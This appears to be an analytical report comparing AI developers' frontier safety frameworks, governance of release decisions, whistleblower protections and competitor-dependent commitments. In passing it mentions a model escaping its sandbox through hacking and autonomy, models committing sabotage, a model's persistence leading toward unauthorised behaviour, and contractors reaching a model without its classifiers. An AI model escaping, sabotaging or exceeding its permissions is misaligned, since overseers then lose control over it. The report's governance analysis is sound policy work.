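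The standard for how much protection is enough is now in recommendations for the whole industry. For known weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

The new approach makes it easier to replace a safeguard with a better one, but it is a weaker gate. The 2025 policy stated the conditions under which Anthropic could release a model. Apart from some promises that depend on competitors, the current policy has no rule that forbids a release if the argument is inadequate.

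### Releasing a model to some people only

A company can restrict access to a model as a middle option between full release and no release. OpenAI's framework suggests checking identities, limiting how much each customer can use the model, and gradually expanding access to larger groups. Anthropic restricted access in 2026 with its paired Mythos and Fable models. It limited Mythos 5 to invited users, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and released Fable, the same model with broader classifiers, to the public.

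A wider release is more likely to reach someone who wants to cause mass harm. Suppose one user in a million does. A public release to 50 million people would reach about 50 of them, while a release to 5,000 people chosen at random would have about a 0.5% chance of reaching at least one. But people apply for restricted access because they want the blocked abilities, and attackers may be especially keen to apply, so the company's vetting has to be good enough to offset that.

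Some evidence suggests that the combination works. Anthropic (2026) described misuse, including biological misuse, that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case involving Mythos or Fable models was one in which someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another model. However, the company selected the most notable cases, and the Mythos and Fable models had existed for only part of the period.

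People can also get around access restrictions. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. For about two weeks, Mythos Preview could be reached this way without classifiers to block biological requests. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web. Nobody took the weights. This kind of unauthorized access would also undermine Google DeepMind's exemption for trusted testers, because the exemption's safety depends on who can use the model.

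### Review after release

Safeguards can stop working after release, and people can find new ways to use a model. Google DeepMind may revise a safety case in response to incidents, and it sends material changes to the relevant governance body for review. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected.

Anthropic's 2025 report had a more specific plan. The company would watch for public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and differences in protection between its products. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the official responsible for the policy would have to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic would also reassess the whole argument at least once a year.

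These duties to respond begin only after someone notices a problem. The contractor gap lasted 11 months partly because the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the records that might have revealed it. Anthropic was testing for consistent protection across its products, which did not include the contractors' platforms. A company could find such gaps sooner by regularly sending a harmless test request through every channel, including internal ones, and checking that its classifiers block it.

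An updated model does not always need to repeat the whole process. OpenAI reuses safeguards from earlier releases where its old reports still apply, and thinks most releases may need few new ones.

Google DeepMind compares an update with the last fully assessed version, which keeps small improvements from adding up unnoticed. Five updates that each improve a model by 10% make it 1.1^5, or about 1.6, times as capable. Comparing each update only with the previous one might never show a meaningful change.

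Anthropic's earlier policy set a six-month deadline for new tests because an old model can become more dangerous as techniques for using and training it improve. The current policy has no such deadline for individual models, but each Risk Report must cover every public model, so Anthropic still has to reconsider the old ones at least every six months.

### Whether outsiders can check the decision

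OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the phrase gives almost no information, because it would be the right standard for any dangerous model. The framework suggests useful evidence, such as how quickly OpenAI fixes a jailbreak, but gives no passing score. OpenAI sets such scores internally for individual safeguards and has not promised to publish them. For models above the High threshold, it promises to publish information about the safeguards, with redactions where necessary.

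Google DeepMind's definition of adequate safeguards is circular, because it considers them adequate if they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". The company adds that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", which allows a product's value to affect how much risk is acceptable. An outsider can check whether the company followed the process, if it publishes enough, but not whether the risk was in fact acceptable.

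Anthropic's ratings have the same problem. In August 2026, it raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". It had a copy of Mythos 5 with access to internal messages and documents review the draft. According to that review, senior people had argued both for and against the change. If people with access to the full evidence cannot agree on the rating, readers of a redacted report have little hope of checking it. Outside reviewers with more access can at least judge the reasoning, as METR did when it found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

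A threshold's wording can also change the outcome. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons once covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Since May 2026, it has covered only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August report says that Anthropic's models may give these attackers significant help but do not reach the new threshold. The change may well be an improvement, but readers who see only the finding would not know that the models might have crossed the old threshold.

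Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of catastrophe, so the companies have a good reason for not stating an acceptable one. They could still set numerical limits for safeguards. For example, Anthropic estimated that a serious public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five, and outside researchers could check this by testing public jailbreaks and counting the days. Anthropic said only that it would consider costly countermeasures if jailbreaks were available far more often than expected. It could have promised to restrict the model once the count passed a stated limit.

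## Who signs off

When a company promises to release a model only if the remaining risk is "acceptable", the effect of that promise depends on who decides what is acceptable. At most large AI companies, executives decide. The companies differ in who prepares the evidence, who can argue against a release, and whether anyone outside management must approve it.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Under Anthropic's current policy, the company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually also consult trusted outsiders. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for development and release can go ahead.

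Once they have approved the report, they send it to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. They include the experts' internal criticism, but the directors read it after the decision. The board can overrule or replace the chief executive, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require a release to wait until the directors have read the report.

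The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger. The policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk plays the "major role" that triggers this rule. The chief executive and the officer see the draft first, so they would probably make that judgment. They could keep the decision to themselves by treating rivals' models as background. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, which gives it a way to challenge them.

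Most new models come out between two Risk Reports. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and release decisions for these models. Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly on training, test results and safeguards, but it does not have to notify the board of each release.

The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it in unclear cases, reviews major contracts and receives reports of violations. The advantage is that one person knows the rules thoroughly and cannot blame another department, but the officer may have to judge whether a release he or she approved broke the policy. To address this, Anthropic requires that at least one board member receive any report about the officer's own conduct.

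In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder can stand up to a chief executive more easily than a junior compliance officer could. But a founder also owns part of the company, and a chief science officer helps direct the research that the policy is supposed to restrain.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend for or against a release, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. Under Appendix B of OpenAI's framework, the leadership that the group advises also appoints its members and chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership can reappoint them. An adviser who wants to stay on therefore has some reason not to object too often, even if nobody has ever lost a place for objecting.

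The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation does not require a majority. The framework sets no quorum and gives an outvoted member no way to appeal to the board. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but does not promise to record dissent.

The framework has an emergency procedure. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the group to handle a report urgently, and the chair should work with the leadership on an immediate response. The procedure is for new dangers, not rushed launches, but an executive in a hurry to launch would not need it because the leadership can decide without the group.

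The board's Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check. When it began in May 2024, its four members included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024), so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. After a 90-day review, OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendations, which included independent governance for safety and security. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the committee as overseeing major model releases.

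Under the framework, the committee can demand reports from OpenAI's leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or require a different course. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can also halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. But the framework does not require the committee's consent before a launch, so the committee has to choose to intervene, and it depends heavily on executives for the information it would need to object.

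Directors who understand the tests can ask better questions. In September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the board of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. He had helped design the first safety frameworks and had since worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Foundation, he also sits on its Safety and Security Committee, but is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the company that sells the models. His formal influence on releases therefore comes mainly through the committee, whose authority covers both organisations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported more broadly that he was joining both boards.

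European law has given another board a role at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. The framework makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU, but its section on responsibilities does not specify whether they could block a European release that the chief executive had approved.

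OpenAI also seeks outside advice. In the Bloomberg brief *OpenAI*, Coulton (2025) reported plans for a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced cybersecurity practitioners who would work closely with the company's teams. The council may notice dangers that staff have missed, but its role is advisory, so it could not stop a launch.

### Google DeepMind and four other companies

The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework is three sentences long. It describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". Elsewhere, the framework refers to the body that must approve a release only as "the appropriate governance function".

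The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called this section of the framework thin. It leaves out who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 3.1 is a step backwards in one respect, because it no longer names any bodies that might approve the company's response when a model sets off an alert. The February 2025 version named three, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council.

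As written, Google DeepMind's procedure is stricter than OpenAI's because a governance body must approve the release, not just advise on it. But that body could be a committee of independent experts or the executives who want to launch the product. Google could clarify this by naming the office that decides, without naming its members.

Four other companies give more or less detail in frameworks published in 2025:

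- Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* sends the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. The recommendation has to argue that safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh what remains.
- Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* requires the testing teams to report any result above a threshold to the senior vice president for the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and make the final decision on launch.
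- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* has research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields as needed. A leadership team can then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.
- xAI's *Risk Management Framework* states that the company intends to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers, but doesn't name a person or body that approves releases.

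| Company | Who prepares or reviews the case | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal specialists, with criticism from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, which must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Safety staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board and its Safety and Security Committee |
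| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, and outside ones as needed | "The appropriate governance function" | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend deployment | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Board, with independent internal audit |
| Amazon | Testing teams | Senior leadership | Not specified |
| Meta | Research or product teams and other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified |
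| xAI | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified |

Microsoft does the most to separate the decision from model development, since the officers who decide are responsible for governance. Amazon also brings in a security chief and lawyers, who have less reason than the head of the model team to want an early launch.

None of the seven frameworks requires consent from someone outside management before every release of a dangerous model. The power to reverse the decision afterwards is a fair substitute if the company can withdraw the model, but it is of little use once the company has published the weights or a model has broken into someone's servers.

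### What staff can see and report

Employees may notice a bad decision before any director does. To challenge it, they need to see the reasoning behind it and have a safe way to object.

Anthropic used to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share with its entire workforce as it grows.

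Even 200 readers can be a useful check. Suppose a report contains a serious error and each reader has only a 1% chance of noticing it and speaking up. If the readers act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. In reality they are less independent, because they work for the same company, many own shares in it, and most will miss an error that depends on information left out of the report. For 11 months, for example, nobody writing or reading these reports knew about the contractor gap described above.

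OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. A summary may help a programmer see that the official finding conflicts with what the model does every day, but it would rarely show where the assessment went wrong.

For staff who believe that the company has broken its policy, Anthropic offers the most detailed promises:

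- They can report anonymously or under their own names, and they have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer.
- The company must investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person from retaliation.
- The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those that the company could not substantiate.
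- If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly.

The quarterly update is especially valuable, because executives can't keep a complaint from the directors simply by deciding that it has no merit.

OpenAI directs employees to its separate Raising Concerns Policy and promises to track and investigate possible violations of the framework. Microsoft offers anonymity and protection from retaliation. xAI's 2025 framework mentions protection for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

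California's SB 53 has made some of these protections law. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, it protects whistleblowers who report violations of its requirements or specific and substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and inform its officers and directors every quarter. These rules do not cover all employees, so an engineer in another department who finds a problem may have weaker protection than a safety researcher.

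Anonymity also protects people less on small teams. If only six people worked on a test, an anonymous complaint about it has six likely authors. Protection from retaliation therefore matters more for specialised safety work than anonymous reporting does.

Former employees are another source of information, if they are free to talk. In 2024, OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former employees who criticised the company could have lost shares they had already earned. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Any non-disparagement clause it does use must also let them disclose that the clause exists.

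Companies still have secrets to protect, but leak investigations can make staff nervous about reporting legitimate concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. This doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising a concern, but it gives the company a reason to tell its remaining researchers exactly what they may disclose and to whom.

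### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

An advisory group depends on others to gather the evidence it reviews. Under OpenAI's first framework, a Preparedness team gathered that evidence, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Dent (2026) repeated this account in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

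According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, had joined from Anthropic only in February. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

OpenAI denied the central claim of the Financial Times report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the denial.

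In both accounts, specialists are responsible for separate dangers. The accounts differ on whether these specialists still form a team. OpenAI's best evidence that they do is that they all report to the same person.

The reorganisation does not appear to break OpenAI's rules under either account. The 2025 framework assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board, but none to a Preparedness team. A company can therefore follow its framework as written while making large changes to the staff who produce the evidence.

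The Next Web noted that warnings can get filed and forgotten in a central team, while specialists who sit with the engineers understand the systems better and can fix problems sooner. But a specialist whose manager also has to deliver the product may find it harder to insist on a delay.

Some dangers also span specialties. For example, a model might need both hacking skill and the ability to work alone for long periods to escape its sandbox. The cybersecurity and autonomy results might look manageable separately, so someone has to consider them together. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, that would have to be Jain or the advisory group.

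OpenAI showed in the following weeks that it could still stop a release. In late September it delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the danger of unauthorised behaviour. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The delay is good evidence that a warning from researchers could reach someone with the power to act on it. But it came at a time of intense public pressure, and the company announced it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

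A few days later, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained in an essay in The Atlantic why he had resigned. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch, leaving too little room for care. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

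Robinson told NPR that the culture at OpenAI was "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). This is one person's view, but few people were better placed to see how the reports were produced. If he is right, a better chart of who approves what would help only a little, because people in a hurry can follow every step of a procedure without giving anyone time to find a problem.

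### The case for letting executives decide

Executives know things that outside directors don't, such as how reliable a test has been, which safeguards are late and what the company could do instead of releasing the model. They can also act on their decision by moving engineers from a product to its safeguards or giving a testing team more computing power, which a committee with only a veto can't do.

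Executives can also act fast. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its model Astra, and told the public the next day, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A board of part-time directors might have needed several days to meet. Speed is a weaker reason to let executives approve public releases, which a company usually plans weeks ahead. A company could reasonably let executives stop work at once but require a second approval to start or resume it.

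The accountability argument for having a named chief executive sign off is that they cannot shift the blame to a committee. If five bodies all have to approve a release, each may assume that another has checked the difficult part. This is a real danger and a reason to divide duties clearly rather than require many signatures.

Accountability for rare disasters works badly because a reckless decision usually turns out well. If each release carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, an executive who approves ten releases still has about a 90% chance of avoiding one (0.99^10). The cost of a delay, by contrast, appears in the next quarter's results.

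### The case against

Executives answer for revenue, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Even an honest executive who estimates the risk correctly can therefore still have reason to approve a dangerous release. Suppose an early release would earn a company $1 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times the gain. But if the company is worth $50 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. Its shareholders can expect to profit from the release even though everyone else would bear most of the expected damage.

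The pressure may be especially strong now. When The Next Web reported on the Preparedness team, OpenAI was heading for a stock market listing, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core business.

Moving the decision to the board solves only part of this problem, since directors normally answer to shareholders too. Anthropic's trustees are better placed because they own no shares. The OpenAI Foundation has a public mission but also owns a large stake in OpenAI Group, so a delay that lowers the company's value also leaves the Foundation less money for its work.

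### What other industries have tried

Banks have long faced a similar conflict, because a trader's profits arrive at once and the losses may come years later. Many large companies divide risk management into "three lines". The people who run the business manage its risks day to day, and a separate risk department challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of to management.

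At AI companies, the researchers and product teams are the first line of defense, and OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's internal critics partly serve as the second. The third line is the least developed. Microsoft's framework mentions independent internal audit. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a third-party check of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

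Jonas Schuett argued in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI developers should have auditors who are independent of senior management. These auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that an audit team adds friction and that there is little empirical evidence for its benefits.

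There is better evidence on the second line. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score depended partly on the chief risk officer's seniority, including their pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks did better during the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive.

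These studies do not prove that the arrangement itself protected the banks, because cautious banks may be more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer. Banks also have long records of bad loans to learn from, while AI companies are trying to prevent disasters that have never happened. Even so, the findings are a reason to doubt a structure like OpenAI's, in which the chief executive chooses the advisers, appoints their chair and can decide without them.

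OpenAI could fix much of this without giving up executive control. The board committee could appoint the advisory group's chair, and any formal objection from the group could suspend a release until the committee had considered it. The chief executive would still make nearly all decisions, and would need the directors' agreement only to overrule the company's safety experts. Anthropic could do something similar by letting either the board or the Trust decide whether marginal risk plays a major role in a report before the two executives sign it.

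## What companies may do when rivals move ahead

A company that holds back a dangerous model may see a competitor release a similar one with weaker safeguards. The delay then protects the public less than the company had hoped, and the company loses at least as much by waiting. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allow for this, usually by considering marginal risk, the danger their own model adds. They differ in how far a rival's behaviour can justify relaxing their own precautions.

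### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework has a section on marginal risk. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
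- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could allow this, but only if the rival lacked comparable safeguards and OpenAI's own were still better.

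The third condition prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other forever, since they can't both be the more protective one. But it lets the least careful company set the standard. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and three companies score 90, 80 and 40. The first two could both drop to 41 and truthfully say they were still safer than the third.

That leaves the first condition as the main constraint, and it depends on the word "meaningfully". If ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5%, and each considers its own increase too small to matter, the total rises by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Measuring from a fixed starting point would reveal the increase. OpenAI measures its biology threshold against the tools of 2021, but the marginal risk clause doesn't specify a starting point.

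OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. In this ordinary review, OpenAI is not required to announce that the comparison lowered the standard. In the document it wrote to meet legal requirements, OpenAI says it does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. It states no exception to this rule for competitors, but it decides what level of risk is acceptable.

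Google DeepMind also considers other available models when it judges residual risk. It may accept its existing protection of a model's weights because other developers protect similar models equally well. This makes some sense, because a thief who cannot steal Google's model may be able to steal an equally capable one elsewhere. But no company has to improve its security if every company uses its competitors' security as the standard.

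Google DeepMind's weapons threshold uses a baseline without generative AI, so rivals' models should not affect whether a model reaches the threshold, only how the company responds.

### What Anthropic promised before 2026

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model became dangerous before the protections were ready. According to GovAI, the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it.

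The second version of the policy still included the promise to pause. In the opening summary of version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed level 3 protections that Anthropic could not provide at once, it would first look for equally safe temporary measures. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

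However, version 2 had a broader exception for competitors. In version 2.2, it was in a footnote on page 13, attached to a sentence about changing the policy. It applied if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to remain safer than the rival.

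The promise was also vague about the most dangerous models. Anthropic expected them to need level 4 protections, but it never fully defined that level.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

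Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. These are the main points in the current version, 3.4:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as level 3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
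| New chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
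| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test alignment systematically | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the AI's own goals |

As with known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation on misaligned AI but does not guarantee it. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk, and this is where its plan is furthest from the recommendation. The recommended controls would have to restrain even a company's chief executive, while several of Anthropic's own measures are research goals.

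Anthropic publishes such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the rewrite introduced along with Risk Reports. One goal is to get better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to lower a goal just because it has missed it.

Anthropic also has to disclose more if it relies on marginal risk, that is, if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because competitors create much of that risk. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with theirs, and explain how the comparison affected the decision and what benefits it expects from continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation, and may also need approval from the board and the Long-Term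 Benefit Trust.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. Governments had been slow to act, and some safeguards were beyond any one company. RAND, for example, considers its highest security level "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

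GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences could be so burdensome. Version 3.0 removed the threshold for entry-level AI research two weeks after Anthropic struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 crossed it. Crossing it would not have forced a pause, though the timing looks suspicious. Anthropic would have needed only level 3 security, which it already had, and the affirmative case described earlier.

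### Promises that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of the current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that have crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

- *Anthropic is ahead.* It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
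- *Competitors have strong safeguards.* Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their protections as far as it can tell, and delay until it does.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and that it could adopt at similar cost. It does not promise to delay a model to do so.

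The appendix does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says this is the situation it is preparing for, and the company has no duty to delay in it. The two duties also may not apply yet, because Anthropic found in November that its newest model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic expects that even later it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

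In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in other cases, and its policy now says it "would strongly consider" doing so. This wording allows the company to be cautious but makes no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements for future models, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker requirements and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

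### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. In its view, if one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research, and the result could be "a world that is less safe". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

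Critics reply that Anthropic broke a promise to stop that staff and the public had relied on. According to GovAI, many people seem to have understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and might have spurred others to act. GovAI doubts that a company would have the same effect if it reported that a model's risk was unacceptable but released the model anyway.

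Anthropic did not break the written terms by changing them, because the policy allowed the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic had also warned in a footnote on page 13 that competitors might lead it to lower its safeguards. But the promise appeared without that exception in the policy's opening summary, and few readers would have expected a footnote to qualify it. By Anthropic's own account, the situation that justified the change had not yet occurred, so the company withdrew the promise before keeping it became a burden. The critics are right that people had good reason to feel misled.

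GovAI's authors disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it for now and use the exception later, or drop it openly. They preferred the last option because a company that planned to use the exception would be tempted to argue that it added little to the risk. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

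Anthropic's honesty about a promise it would not keep is an improvement, but it does not explain why the company withdrew so much. Anthropic could have kept a duty to pause wherever it can meet the required standard by itself, and moved the exception for competitors to the first page. GovAI suggests other promises that would not depend on rivals, such as a minimum investment in the Roadmap's safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

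### An example with two companies

The other objection to the marginal risk standard is that if every company uses it, it constrains none of them. A hypothetical example shows when this objection holds and when Anthropic's argument holds.

Suppose only two companies build the most advanced models. Over the next few years, company A's models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and company B's have a 10% chance. If both continue and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%.

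If A stops, its 2% disappears. Whether the world becomes safer depends on what B does next:

| What happens at B after A stops | B's risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10% | Safer than 11.8% |
| B slows down, because it no longer fears losing to A | 6% | Much safer |
| B hires A's staff, moves faster and has no safer rival to learn from | 13% | Less safe |

A careless rival is therefore not enough to justify A's decision to continue. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it also makes B more dangerous, by more than 1.8 percentage points. In general, if A's risk is *a* and B's is *b*, B's risk would have to rise above:

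*a* + *b* − *ab*

The more dangerous A's models are, the harder it is to defend continuing. If A's risk were 10% instead of 2%, A's pause would do harm only if B's risk rose from 10% to more than 19%.

Now suppose that each company's models carry a 10% risk, and that if either company stopped alone, the other's risk would rise to 20%. If both continue, the total risk is 19%. Each company can correctly say that stopping alone would raise the total risk, so both continue. Anthropic's argument then holds for each company separately, but the critics are right about the result, because the risk from these models would disappear if both stopped.

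The companies could escape this by each promising to stop if the other does, provided that each can verify that the other has stopped. In its appendix, Anthropic commits to less than this. The appendix can help to keep strong safeguards in place, but it doesn't give companies with weak safeguards a way out. If two evenly matched companies with strong safeguards both adopted it, each would have to match the other's. If both had weak safeguards, neither would have to delay, because neither would be ahead or have a rival with strong safeguards to match.

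### What evidence would decide it

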